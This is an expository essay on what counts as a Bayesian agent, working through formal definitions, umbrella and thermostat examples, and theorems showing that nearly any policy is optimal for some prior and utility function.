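# Defining a Bayesian Agent So That Not Everything Counts as One

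## What a Bayesian agent is, and what a test for one would have to do

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, a Bayesian agent is a system that assigns probabilities to several hypotheses about how the world works, revises them as it gets new information, and chooses the actions that are best on average by its own values. The name comes from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Economists and game theorists use the idea as a model of rational choice, and computer scientists use it as an ideal for machines that learn.

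The definition is clear enough as a recipe for building an agent, but it is far weaker as a test for telling agents from other things. An observer sees only an unfamiliar object's inputs and outputs, and nearly any pattern of outputs fits some choice of beliefs and goals. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) proved one form of this result in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, showing that every system can be interpreted in terms of goals and beliefs, though possibly only in a trivial way. Whether a better test exists depends first on the exact content of the definition.

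### The formal definition

A system and its environment exchange signals in turns. On turn $t$, the system outputs an action $a_t$ and the environment returns an input $x_t$, such as a camera image or a temperature reading. The history, $h_t = a_1x_1\dots a_tx_t$, is the sequence of actions and inputs so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, after every possible history. It therefore covers situations that the system will never meet, so nobody could determine the whole policy by watching the system.

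A world model, $\nu$, is a hypothesis that gives the probability of each next input, given the history and the action taken. The agent starts with a collection $\mathcal{M}$ of such models and gives each one a prior weight $w(\nu)$ above zero, with all the weights adding up to 1. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), which builds a learning program on this plan, uses the weighted average of the models, $\xi$, to make predictions. After a history, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior:

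$$w(\nu \mid h_t) = w(\nu)\,\frac{\nu(x_{1:t}\mid a_{1:t})}{\xi(x_{1:t}\mid a_{1:t})}, \qquad \xi(x_{1:t}\mid a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal M} w(\nu)\,\nu(x_{1:t}\mid a_{1:t}).$$

Here $\nu(x_{1:t}\mid a_{1:t})$ is the probability the model assigned to the inputs so far, given the actions. A model gains weight if it assigned the actual inputs a higher probability than the average did, and loses weight if it assigned a lower one.

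Goals enter through a utility function $u$, which scores whole histories. The value of a policy $\pi$ after a history is its expected utility under the posterior:

$$V^{\pi}(h_t)=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal M} w(\nu\mid h_t)\;\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\left[u \mid h_t\right].$$

In the strict sense, a Bayesian agent follows a policy that has the highest value for a given prior and utility function. Such a policy is called Bayes-optimal for that prior and utility function.

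For example, someone arrives in an unfamiliar town with two models of its weather. Wet gives each day an 80 per cent chance of rain, and Dry gives it 20 per cent. The newcomer's prior is 0.3 for Wet and 0.7 for Dry. On the first day the newcomer stays indoors and sees rain. Multiplying each model's prior by the probability it gave to rain yields 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for Wet and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for Dry. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.38, gives a posterior of about 0.63 for Wet and 0.37 for Dry. The chance of rain on the second day is then 0.63 × 0.8 + 0.37 × 0.2, or about 0.58.

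The newcomer must now decide whether to take an umbrella. A dry walk without it has a utility of 10, a soaking has a utility of 0, and a walk with the umbrella has a utility of 5 whatever the weather. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of about 4.2, so the newcomer takes it. After a dry first day, the chance of rain would have been only 0.26 and leaving the umbrella at home would have had an expected utility of 7.4, so the newcomer would have left it.

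### Acting as if, and doing it inside

The definition describes a calculation but leaves open whether the agent has to carry it out. On the behavioural reading, a system is a Bayesian agent if its policy is one the calculation would yield. On the structural reading, something inside the system has to hold the models, adjust the weights and compare the options. The umbrella policy is to carry an umbrella after rain and leave it at home after a dry day. Someone who just followed these two rules from a card would make the same choices as the newcomer who did the arithmetic.

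Russell and Norvig make a similar distinction in the chapter *Intelligent Agents* of their textbook on artificial intelligence. Their "agent function" is the table of responses that an outsider could in principle compile, and their "agent program" is whatever produces those responses. Different programs can have the same function. Leike's thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) includes the result that maximising under the posterior is equivalent to maximising under the prior, conditional on the history. Ties aside, an outsider therefore can't distinguish an agent that works out one complete plan at the start and then just follows it from one that recalculates on every turn.

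Writers on the subject tend towards the behavioural reading. In *How We Picture Bayesian Agents* (2024), Wentworth describes the picture most people seem to have, in which the system lists every possible course of the world with a probability, updates every entry by Bayes' rule at each new observation, and takes the action with the highest average utility over the list. Wentworth writes that people typically define Bayesian agents as agents whose behaviour matches this picture.

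Wentworth finds the picture misleading as an account of an agent's internal workings. The list grows exponentially with the size of the world, whereas a diagram of causes and effects grows in proportion to it if each thing depends directly on only a few others. An agent also doesn't need to compute expected utility in full. To choose between two lunches, it needs only the difference in their expected utility, and most of what it cares about is the same either way. A structural definition that required the literal list would exclude the designs that could work.

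The two readings can also conflict in the other direction. Wentworth imagines a program that models itself as living in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, and that tries to maximise the number of gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid. Its input comes from a light sensor in an office and its output drives a motor. Its predictions are mostly wrong and it does nothing of interest. Wentworth still considers it a valid Bayesian agent, though an observer without access to the code would have little reason to agree.

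*Standard agent properties* (Yudkowsky, 2015) gives a looser description that fits real machines better. Boundedly rational agents, which have limited computing power, have probabilistic models of the world and update them on what they sense. They have preferences that a utility function can quantify, and they choose among actions by comparing expected consequences, in real time and in a noisy, uncertain environment. Exact Bayesian inference requires more computation than they have, and exact maximisation does too, except in very simple cases.

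The list implicitly assumes that the agent has some equivalent of Occam's razor, a prior that penalises complicated hypotheses. Without one, Yudkowsky notes, Bayesian inference does not much constrain the agent's conclusions. The umbrella case shows how this can happen. Suppose the newcomer gives half the prior weight to a third model, on which it rains on the first day and never again. This model predicted the first day's rain with certainty, so the observation increases its weight, and the chance of rain on the second day falls to about 16 per cent. The newcomer now leaves the umbrella at home because it rained, despite having applied Bayes' rule correctly.

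### Four systems to try a definition on

Definitions of agency are hard to compare in the abstract, so we will apply each one to the same four cases: a rock, a thermostat, a lookup table that copies a planner's moves, and a planner with limited computation that makes mistakes.

The rock has inputs of a kind, such as sunlight and rain, and one constant output, which is to stay still. That policy is optimal for anyone who believes that no action makes any difference. A good definition has to exclude the rock, because one that includes it doesn't distinguish agents from anything else.

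The thermostat at least responds to its surroundings. Wooldridge, in a textbook chapter also called *Intelligent Agents*, gives its whole decision procedure as two rules, which turn the heating on if the room is too cold and off if the temperature is OK. A good definition should either exclude the thermostat or rank it low.

The definition has to include planners that make mistakes, such as human beings, or a chess program that searches some moves ahead, estimates the positions it reaches and sometimes blunders. The strict definition handles such cases badly. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, considers it a serious drawback of the classical picture that exact updating and exact maximisation require unlimited computing power. The best-known formal Bayesian agent, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, considers every computable environment and gives more weight to the simpler ones. No computer can run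 it, and *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, describes its equation as incomputable. The strict definition therefore ranks the rock, which is perfectly optimal given suitable beliefs, above the chess program, which falls short of the one goal that anybody would naturally attribute to it.

An otherwise Bayesian agent can still make some errors. Wentworth points out that an agent can save effort by storing the values of intermediate steps, such as having money, but these stored values can become inconsistent with one another or with the utility function. The agent then acts inconsistently until it detects and repairs the mismatch. Under a structural definition, we can describe this as a fault in a planner, whereas a strict behavioural definition lets us say only that the policy is not optimal for the planner's goal.

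The lookup table is the hardest of the four cases. Russell and Norvig describe a "table-driven agent" that stores an action for every possible sequence of inputs and only looks up the current one. They estimate that a table for chess would need at least 10<sup>150</sup> entries, while the observable universe has fewer than 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, so the full version will remain a thought experiment. The table's policy is identical to the planner's, so a behavioural definition must classify both the same way. A structural definition can exclude the table because nothing in it models the world or compares options. But whatever filled in the entries did plan, and one could argue that the agent is the table together with its maker. Neither classification is obviously right, but a good definition should still classify the table, and for a reason that someone can state.

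### The dispute over thermostats

Textbooks have long used the thermostat as their simplest example of an agent. Russell and Norvig count as an agent anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. The lecture slides *Intelligent agents*, by Russell, Norvig and Roli, list thermostats alongside humans and robots. *Agents Situated in Environments*, from another textbook, adds that a thermostat has embedded preferences, though it arguably does not know them.

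McGregor and colleagues place Russell and Norvig on one side of the dispute, along with Wooldridge and Jennings's *Intelligent Agents: Theory and Practice* (1995). On the other side they place the philosophers Hans Jonas and Fred Dretske, who hold that a thermostat may behave in some ways as if it were an agent but is not truly one. Placing Wooldridge and Jennings on the first side needs a qualification, because even their weak notion of agency requires social ability, meaning communication with other agents, which a household thermostat lacks. Wooldridge, writing alone, does hold that any control system can be viewed as an agent, but he reserves the term "intelligent agent" for something more flexible.

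According to Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), Dretske counts an output as an action only if an internal state of the system correlates with some feature of the environment, the system has learned to produce the output when in that state, and the learning happened partly because of the correlation. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets qualifies. A thermostat does not, because its manufacturer connected the internal state that tracks temperature to the heater. Dennett objected that it is unclear why learning should matter when evolution or design could set up the same connection. Butlin grants Dretske the learning requirement but still finds the theory too lenient, because it would count AlexNet, a neural network that only labels images, as an agent.

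The two sides are partly answering different questions. Russell and Norvig offer their notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not as an absolute division of the world into agents and non-agents. They write that one could call a pocket calculator an agent, but that doing so would hardly help anyone understand it. Dretske wants to know what an action really is. McGregor and colleagues hold that a theory should explain in what sense even a thermostat behaves like an agent, whether or not it lacks something essential. Levine treats agency as a matter of degree, ranking a thermostat below a chess engine and a chess engine below a human. Such a ranking could satisfy most of these writers if someone can say what increases along the scale, a question Levine leaves open.

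### The demands on a definition

A definition of a Bayesian agent has to exclude something. This is hard under the intentional stance, Daniel Dennett's name for predicting a system by treating it as rational, with beliefs and desires. Wooldridge and Jennings conclude that more or less anything fits such a description. They quote Yoav Shoham's example of a light switch, which one can coherently treat as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes that its user wants current. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes that talk of beliefs and wants is legitimate only where it unifies episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common.

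A definition also has to tolerate error, but each allowance for mistakes lets more systems in. With a generous enough allowance, even a rock would count as a chess player that always runs out of time. The allowance therefore needs an independently justified limit, such as one based on how much computation the system can perform.

The definition should also be operational, meaning that it specifies which observations or measurements determine whether a system is a Bayesian agent. McGregor and colleagues assume a theorist who knows the whole policy, including how the system would respond to inputs it never receives. Real observers see only one history or a few. Even the complete umbrella policy isn't enough to identify the newcomer's beliefs, because a prior of 0.5 for each model leads to the same two choices as the prior of 0.3 and 0.7. A structural definition avoids this difficulty but creates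 another, because the observer must examine the system's internal states and needs a rule for deciding which are probabilities and which are utilities.

Finally, the definition must not be circular. An observer can always make a system look rational by copying its behaviour into the beliefs or goals they attribute to it. McGregor and colleagues show that for any deterministic system, there is an imagined environment in which the system can succeed only by doing exactly what it does, which makes its behaviour uniquely optimal there. But this attribution is trivial, because the observer must already know everything the system would do before they can write it down.

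## Why every policy is optimal for some prior and utility function

An observer can make any system look rational, whatever it believes, by attributing to it a goal for which its behaviour is optimal. If the goal has to be an ordinary, sensible one, the observer can instead choose a prior that makes the behaviour optimal.

The simplest attribution is a utility function that gives every history the same score. Every policy, including the rock's, then maximises expected utility. But this doesn't explain why the rock stays still, since rolling downhill would have been just as good. Most of the constructions that follow make the system's own behaviour better than the alternatives.

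### Writing the behaviour into the goals

The simplest construction appears in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, which credits it to the AI researcher Rohin Shah. For any history a system produces, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to that history and 0 to every other. A policy that takes a different action at any point in the observed history cannot produce it, so its expected utility is 0. The system's own policy has an expected utility equal to the probability of the inputs it received, which is above zero under any prior that allowed for them.

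This covers only the path the system took. If the newcomer with the umbrella has seen one wet day, the utility function doesn't determine what they would have done after a dry one. To cover a whole deterministic policy, the observer can give a score of 1 to every history in which every action follows the policy, and 0 to the rest. The policy then has an expected utility of 1, the highest possible, under every prior.

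Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, scores single actions instead. His function $U(h,a)$ equals 1 if the policy would take action $a$ after history $h$, and 0 otherwise, so the policy scores 1 on every turn, which is the maximum. This works if the number of turns doesn't depend on the actions taken. If deviating from the policy could prolong the interaction, another policy might lose one point now and gain several later. Scoring whole histories avoids this problem because a single deviation loses the entire score.

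Shah points to an earlier version by Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They wanted to show that some reward function would make an AI system behave as its user intends. They took the set $H$ of all histories in which the system behaves acceptably, and rewarded the system every few steps if and only if its history so far was in $H$. They call this reward function trivial, then ask whether a machine could represent such a function and learn it from a reasonable amount of data.

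Shah uses the construction to object that if every behaviour fits some utility function, we learn nothing about what a system will do from knowing that it maximises expected utility. His examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with the letter A. Both maximise expected utility under his formula, but he thinks neither pursues a goal in the ordinary sense.

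All these versions choose goals to fit the behavior, and the beliefs make no difference. The rock's goal is to stay still. The thermostat's goal is to switch the heating on whenever its sensor reads cold, which it can achieve even if the heater is broken. The chess program's goal is to make exactly the moves it makes, so under this attribution nothing it does counts as a mistake, even blundering away its queen. The lookup table gets the same goal as the planner it copies.

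It is not enough to rule out goals of this kind by requiring that the utility function concern something recognisable, such as staying dry.

### Writing the behaviour into the beliefs

Zambrano (2004), in *Testable implications of subjective expected utility theory*, considers an analyst who sees everything an agent does but knows neither its preferences nor its beliefs. He proves that any sequence of actions the analyst could observe maximises expected utility for some prior and utility function.

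His example also involves an umbrella. Each day the agent carries it or leaves it at home, and the day turns out rainy or sunny. Carrying it in the rain or leaving it at home in the sun has a utility of 1, and a mismatch has a utility of 0. The analyst records what the agent did each day and then attributes forecasts to it, chosen to fit those actions. The forecast is a 3/4 chance of rain for each day the agent carried the umbrella and a 1/4 chance for each day it left it at home. When the chance of rain is 3/4, carrying the umbrella has an expected utility of 3/4 and leaving it has 1/4. When the chance is 1/4, these values are reversed. Whatever the agent did was therefore optimal given the forecast attributed to it.

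A string of convenient forecasts can come from a single prior updated by Bayes' rule. Let each world model be a complete sequence of weather, with every future day marked as rainy or sunny. The prior treats the days as independent and sets the chance of rain at 3/4 on days when the agent will carry the umbrella and 1/4 on days when it will leave it. Suppose the agent carries the umbrella on the first day, leaves it on the second and carries it on the third, and all three days are sunny. The prior probability of that weather was 1/4 × 3/4 × 1/4, or 3/64. Bayes' rule eliminates every model that began differently and scales up the probabilities of the rest. The forecast for the fourth day doesn't change, because the days are independent under this prior.

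The agent thus obeys Bayes' rule but learns nothing from the weather. After carrying its umbrella through a hundred sunny days, it would still assign probability 3/4 to rain the next morning.

The general proof follows the same steps. It requires at least two actions, and at least as many possible conditions of the environment as actions. The analyst pairs each action with a different condition and assigns a utility of 1 when they match. For each day, the analyst then picks a forecast that makes the recorded action best. A theorem of Kolmogorov's guarantees that a single prior over complete sequences of conditions yields all these forecasts. The agent's actions don't affect the weather in these models, so the best plan is to take the best action for each day. The result therefore holds for any positive discount rate.

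The goal here is ordinary, and the explanation fits because the analyst copied the prior's forecasts from the agent's own future actions. An analyst who instead supposed that the agent likes to carry an umbrella in the sun and get wet in the rain could swap all the forecasts and explain the same record equally well.

Zambrano proves his theorem for one recorded sequence, but the method extends to a deterministic policy if each forecast may depend on the weather so far. For the newcomer's umbrella policy, the method gives rain a probability of 3/4 after rain and 1/4 after a dry day. These probabilities express a sensible belief that weather tends to persist, and someone who holds it responds to evidence. The method therefore produces an absurd belief for one policy and a reasonable belief for another, and it provides no way to distinguish them.

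### A prior that experience cannot correct

Zambrano's stubborn agent is certain that the days are independent. A more open-minded agent would also consider models that predict the weather better, and those models would gain weight. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that considering more models is not enough to guarantee that an agent corrects its mistakes.

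Their agent is AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, which maximises the expected total of its rewards, counting later ones for less. The rewards are numbers between 0 and 1 that arrive as part of its input, so the observer can't change the goal. The prior must give every computable environment a weight above zero, so the observer can't leave out an inconvenient hypothesis and can choose only the sizes of the weights.

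Let $\xi$ be the averaged prediction under some ordinary prior of this kind, and let $\pi$ be any policy that a computer could carry out. Leike and Hutter construct a world model $\nu_\pi$ that makes the same predictions as $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. Once the agent departs from $\pi$, the reward in $\nu_\pi$ is 0 forever, a condition they call hell. They then form a new prior, the dogmatic prior, which gives $\nu_\pi$ a weight of 1/2 and $\xi$ a weight of $\varepsilon/2$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. The weights add up to less than 1, but only their ratio affects the agent's choices.

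Suppose the agent has followed $\pi$ throughout a history $h$. Write $\nu_\pi(h)$ and $\xi(h)$ for the probabilities that the two models gave to the inputs in $h$, given the actions. By Bayes' rule, the posterior weight of the punishing world is

$$w(\nu_\pi\mid h)=\frac{\tfrac12\,\nu_\pi(h)}{\tfrac12\,\nu_\pi(h)+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi(h)}=\frac{\tfrac12}{\tfrac12+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}}=\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

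The second step holds because the two models make identical predictions on this path, so $\nu_\pi(h)=\xi(h)$ and the two terms cancel. The weight therefore doesn't depend on the history, and is the same after a million turns as at the start. Only departing from $\pi$ could provide evidence against hell, and the agent has not yet done so.

It remains to show that the agent won't try one. If it keeps to $\pi$, both models predict the same expected reward, $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)$, on a scale from 0 to 1. If it departs, the punishing world contributes nothing and $\xi$ contributes at most 1, multiplied by its posterior weight of $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. A departure is therefore worth less than $\varepsilon$. The action that $\pi$ prescribes is the only optimal one as long as

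$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)>\varepsilon.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, for instance, the agent gives hell a probability of about 99 per cent and follows $\pi$ as long as it expects more than 1 per cent of the maximum reward. Below that threshold, it has little to lose by deviating and may do so. If the agent has a limited lifetime, the observer can remove this condition by choosing a small enough $\varepsilon$. There are only finitely many histories, and the expected reward after each is above zero, so some $\varepsilon$ is smaller than all of these expected rewards.

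Again, the result depends on the agent's beliefs, but this agent can be a good learner. While it follows its policy, its estimate of that policy's value converges to the truth, but it never finds out about the alternatives. Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that earns a reward for each correct prediction of a binary digit. With a dogmatic prior for a policy that gets every third digit right, it keeps getting a third of them right, although it could get half by tossing a coin.

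Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed measuring a policy's intelligence by its average reward over all computable environments, weighted by a prior. Leike and Hutter show that for any computable policy, some prior of this kind gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They point out that "do nothing" is such a policy, and it is the one a rock follows.

Leike and Hutter also construct an indifference prior, under which every policy is optimal for an agent with a limited lifetime. With two possible actions, we can picture it as a fair coin flip each turn that decides whether the world receives the action the agent chose or the other one. The world is equally likely to receive either action whatever the agent does, so the agent's choices don't change what it should expect. This is a version of the belief under which a rock is optimal, but it still gives every computable environment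 some weight. Leike and Hutter regard the choice of programming language behind each of the two priors as unnatural.

### Why unique optimality keeps rocks and excludes dice

Flat utility functions and the indifference prior are unsatisfying because they make every policy optimal. A natural remedy is to accept an attribution of beliefs and goals only if the system's behaviour is the unique optimal policy under it. Anyone who knew those beliefs and goals could then work out what the system would do. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) shows that when the comparison includes all possible policies, the ones that pass this test are exactly the deterministic ones.

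In this framework, an environment includes an event that counts as success, which may occur on any turn. The agent tries to maximise the probability that success occurs at least once, though it may not be able to tell whether it has already succeeded. For any deterministic policy, we can construct a testing environment. On every turn, this environment returns a random input, with all inputs equally likely, and there is a 3/4 chance of success. If the agent ever takes an action that the policy would not take, success becomes impossible from then on.

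An agent that follows the policy has a 1/4 chance of failing on each turn, so its chance of failing on all of the first $n$ turns is $(1/4)^n$. This shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so the agent is certain to succeed eventually. A rival whose first wrong action comes on the third turn still gets three chances, because the environment determines success on each turn at the same moment as the agent acts. It therefore fails with probability 1/64. A rival that goes wrong only after certain inputs has a smaller chance of failure, but that chance is still above zero because every sequence of inputs can occur, so only the original policy is certain to succeed.

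Any chance of success strictly between 0 and 1 would work in place of 3/4. If the chance were 1, the agent would be sure of success after one turn, so its later actions wouldn't matter and many policies would tie. The construction encodes the behaviour in the beliefs and goals together, so one can read it either as a belief that any slip is fatal or as a desire to act in precisely this way. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't easily separate the two.

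Randomising policies fail for a simpler reason. Suppose always carrying an umbrella succeeds with probability 0.7 and never carrying one succeeds with probability 0.4. Someone who tosses a fair coin once to choose between these two policies succeeds with probability 0.55, which is worse than always carrying the umbrella. If the two policies were equally good, the toss would only tie with them. More generally, any randomising policy is a weighted mixture of other policies, and its chance of success is the same weighted average of theirs. An average can't be higher than all the values in it, so some other policy always does at least as well.

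The requirement therefore sorts systems by whether they are deterministic, which has little to do with agency. The rock, the thermostat and a deterministic lookup table all pass, while a die fails. The rock passes trivially if we allow it only one possible action, because there is no other policy to compare it with. A chess program passes if it always makes the same blunders in the same situations, but fails if its moves depend on a truly random choice of which lines to examine. Replacing the random source with a fixed list of digits makes it pass again, although its play may be no better or worse.

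McGregor and colleagues describe this as, in a sense, a "no-go theorem". Optimal behaviour, even uniquely optimal behaviour, is not special to agents, so an observer cannot use it to recognise them.

Randomness is excluded only when each policy is compared with all possible policies. McGregor and colleagues adapt a puzzle about a driver who wants to leave a motorway at the second of many identical exits but has no memory. Any fixed choice fails, because the driver either turns off at the first exit or never turns off. Turning off at each exit with probability 1/2 succeeds one time in four, and no other policy without memory does as well.

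### Why the complete class theorem is more demanding

Complete class theorems, an older family of results in statistics, look similar. Abraham Wald published the first in 1947. As McGregor and colleagues summarise them, these theorems show, under various assumptions, that every undominated decision rule is Bayes-optimal for some prior over the states of nature. One rule dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one.

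The important difference is that the statistician fixes the problem in advance by listing the possible states, the actions and the loss from each action in each state. Only the prior over the listed states is free. In the newcomer's choice, taking the umbrella has a utility of 5 in any weather. It is optimal if the chance of rain is above 50 per cent, and leaving the umbrella at home is optimal if the chance is below that. Suppose the newcomer also has a leaky umbrella, with a utility of 4 in dry weather and 3 in wet. The sound umbrella dominates it, so no prior over dry and wet weather can make the leaky one the best choice.

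An observer who can choose the utilities or the states of nature, as in the earlier constructions, could justify even the leaky umbrella. They could suppose that its owner enjoys the drips, or keep the utilities and add a state of nature in which lightning strikes anyone with a sound umbrella. Wald's framework allows neither change, which is why his theorem rules out some policies.

Leike and Hutter show that no policy is dominated when the list of states includes every computable environment. If a rival does better than a given policy in some environment, the two must at some point choose different actions after the same history. Another computable environment, a "buddy" of the first policy, reproduces that history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent makes the first policy's choice, and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse there, so it does not dominate the first policy.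 The same argument works against every rival. The requirement that a policy be undominated, which kept Wald's theorem from being trivial, therefore no longer excludes the rock.

### What an observer would have to know

An analyst can add assumptions about the agent to expected utility theory, and the combination may conflict with what the agent does, so Zambrano does not conclude that the theory is empty in practice. He presents his theorem as an instance of a principle from the philosophy of science, that no core set of theoretical assumptions can be contradicted in isolation. This raises the question of how much the analyst has to know.

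Knowing which world models the agent considers may not be enough. If they are the complete weather sequences of his example, the analyst can still account for any record. Knowing that the agent regards the order of wet and dry days as irrelevant rules out forecasts tailored to particular dates, but that may not be enough either. The analyst can still suppose that the agent is certain of one fixed chance of rain, and choose utilities that make it indifferent at exactly that chance. With the newcomer's utilities, that chance would be 50 per cent, where taking the umbrella and leaving it both have an expected utility of 5. An agent with that belief would be maximising expected utility whatever it did.

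The theory becomes refutable when the analyst knows that the agent ignores the order of the days and that its prior is spread over all possible chances of rain. The agent's forecasts must then approach the frequency of rain it observes. If it rains on nine days in ten, an agent with the newcomer's utilities must eventually carry the umbrella every day, and one that kept leaving it at home would refute the theory. An analyst who didn't know the utilities could restore indifference only with utilities that varied with the true chance of rain, and Zambrano concludes that no utility function independent of that chance could account for an arbitrary record.

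Zambrano cites David Pearce's 1984 result that if the analyst knows the agent's preferences, including those over mixtures of actions, the theory rules out strictly dominated choices. Later work found that it rules out little else, because even when the utility functions are known, any pattern of undominated actions could come from an agent that plans ahead and learns by Bayes' rule. Zambrano also cites Larry Epstein's observation that refuting the theory requires choices from at least two different sets of options, made while the agent holds the same beliefs. For example, an analyst might watch whether someone takes an umbrella and whether they accept a bet on rain that same morning.

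These conditions suit economists, who study people and already know a good deal about what people want and how they learn. The conditions are much less useful for testing whether an unfamiliar object is an agent, because the observer doesn't know the object's utilities, how its prior distributes probability, or when its beliefs have stayed the same. An observer who assumed these things would be assuming much of what the test was supposed to establish.

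## Whether Bayesian updating rules anything out

Most of these attributions depend on nobody being able to see what the system believes. But even if an observer could read its probabilities directly, before and after each new piece of information, it would be hard to tell whether the system had broken Bayes' rule. The rule determines exactly how far each input should move a belief, but the calculation depends on which input the system received and how likely it thought each input was, and an observer who sees only the beliefs knows neither.

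### The martingale property

A Bayesian agent can't expect its belief to move in a particular direction. If it expected to be more confident tomorrow, it would already have reason to be more confident today. Its belief is therefore a martingale, meaning that its expected future value equals its present value.

The newcomer with the umbrella starts with a probability of 0.3 for Wet and expects rain with probability 0.38. Rain would raise the belief in Wet to about 0.632, and a dry day would lower it to about 0.097. The expected belief after one day is therefore 0.38 × 0.632 + 0.62 × 0.097, which is 0.3 again. The same holds for any world model $\nu$ and any set of possible inputs $x$, because the agent's own forecast $\xi(x)$ cancels:

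$$\sum_{x}\xi(x)\,w(\nu\mid x)=\sum_{x}\xi(x)\,\frac{w(\nu)\,\nu(x)}{\xi(x)}=w(\nu)\sum_{x}\nu(x)=w(\nu).$$

The changes in belief cancel out on average only if we weight the possible inputs by the agent's own forecast. If the town is wet, it rains with probability 0.8, and the average belief after one day is 0.8 × 0.632 + 0.2 × 0.097, or about 0.52. An observer who followed a thousand newcomers to wet towns would therefore see their average belief in Wet rise from 0.3 to about 0.52, even though they all applied Bayes' rule correctly. A predictable drift is evidence against Bayesian updating only if the observer knows what the agents expected, or knows that their expectations were accurate.

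### What Bayes' rule excludes when the signals are unknown

Molavi (2021), in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, works out what an observer can conclude without knowing how agents think their signals arise. Many identical agents share a prior about some fixed fact, and each then receives its own signal. The observer sees the prior and the exact distribution of posteriors. The agents count as Bayesian if some joint distribution over facts and signals would lead them from that prior to those posteriors by Bayes' rule. This distribution may be wrong, but it must not rule out any signal that actually occurs.

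Let $\mu_0(A)$ be the prior probability of an event $A$, and $\bar\mu_1(A)$ its average posterior probability across the agents. Molavi proves that the agents' beliefs are consistent with Bayes' rule if and only if there is a constant $c$ such that

$$\bar\mu_1(A)\le c\,\mu_0(A)\quad\text{for every event } A.$$

The constant can be as large as we like. If the question has finitely many possible answers, the condition therefore requires only that an answer with a prior probability of zero keeps a probability of zero. If the prior gives every answer a positive probability, any posteriors satisfy the condition.

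In Molavi's example, the fact is either H or L, and every agent starts with a probability of 0.5 for H. Later a quarter of the agents have a probability of 0.8 for H and the rest are certain of it. Nobody's belief has fallen, and the average has risen to 0.95. This looks like plain wishful thinking, but the observer can suppose that the agents considered three signals possible, of which only two ever occur. The method of Molavi's proof gives these joint probabilities:

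| | Signal that leads to 0.8 | Signal that leads to 1 | Signal that never comes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H, in the agents' view | 0.100 | 0.375 | 0.025 | 0.5 |
| L, in the agents' view | 0.025 | 0 | 0.475 | 0.5 |
| Probability the agents expect | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Actual frequency | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |

An agent that receives the signal in the first column divides 0.100 by 0.125 and gets a posterior of 0.8. In the second column, 0.375 divided by 0.375 is 1. The third signal would have lowered the belief in H to 0.05, and the agents gave it a probability of 0.5, so their expected posterior was 0.125 × 0.8 + 0.375 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5. They satisfy the martingale property under their own probabilities, but they are wrong about how often the third signal occurs.

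The agents can be right about everything else. Molavi shows that the observer can also suppose that H is true exactly half the time, as the agents believed at the start. The two signals that arrive would then carry no information, and the agents would grow confident for no good reason while still obeying Bayes' rule. Watching for longer doesn't help the observer, nor does seeing some of the signals, as long as the agents might be receiving others in private.

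The missing signal works because the prior is a mixture of the average posterior and something else. Here 0.5 is halfway between 0.95 and 0.05. In *Misspecified Bayesianism*, Molavi (2025) says such a prior contains a "grain" of the average posterior. This condition is more restrictive when the possible answers have no upper limit, such as the size of the worst flood a town will ever have. Agents who start out thinking enormous floods are extremely improbable can't end up with posteriors that have heavier tails than their prior, where probability falls more slowly as floods get larger.

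The surviving restriction is close to useless for defining agency, and it may even exclude the wrong systems. A rock passes if an observer reads it as having a constant belief of 0.5 in everything. A lookup table that copies a planner's reported probabilities passes whenever the planner does. A thermostat can pass even though it switches between certainty that the room is cold and certainty that it is warm. The theorem concerns a fixed fact, whereas the temperature changes, so the observer can read each state as a belief about the room at that moment. The system most likely to fail is the planner with limited computation. People often dismiss a possibility altogether to save effort and then reconsider it when something surprising happens, which is sensible but gives a positive probability to something that had none.

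### Fixing the signals

Experimenters can learn more because they control what their subjects see. *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty* (Shmaya and Yariv, 2016) shows that even this control is not enough if subjects are free to form their own ideas of how the experiment works. In that case "anything goes", meaning that any behaviour is consistent with standard updating, including behaviour that suggests overconfidence or a stubborn attachment to old beliefs. For instance, the subjects may suspect that the experimenter shows them only the evidence that points one way.

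The theory becomes testable once the procedure limits what subjects can suppose, for example by generating the information in front of them. If a subject watches the experimenter draw a ball from an urn of red and blue balls, it is hard to argue that the subject expected a green one. Subjects may still misjudge how often each colour comes up, but they can't be expecting a signal that never arrives. The prior must then be a weighted average of the posteriors, with positive weight on each.

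With only two possible answers, this means the prior must lie strictly between the lowest and highest posteriors, unless the belief never moves. Molavi's example fails this test because 0.5 doesn't lie between 0.8 and 1. The newcomers in the wet town pass because 0.3 lies between 0.097 and 0.632, even though their average belief rises. But to apply the test, the observer must know the posterior after every possible signal, and a single agent with a single history provides only one of them.

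An observer who could ask an agent about everything it considers relevant would learn much more. Molavi points out that if H and L were the only possibilities in the agent's picture of the world, new information could only leave its belief in H at 0.5 or move it to 0 or 1. An agent with a posterior of 0.8 must also be uncertain about something else, such as whether its source is reliable.

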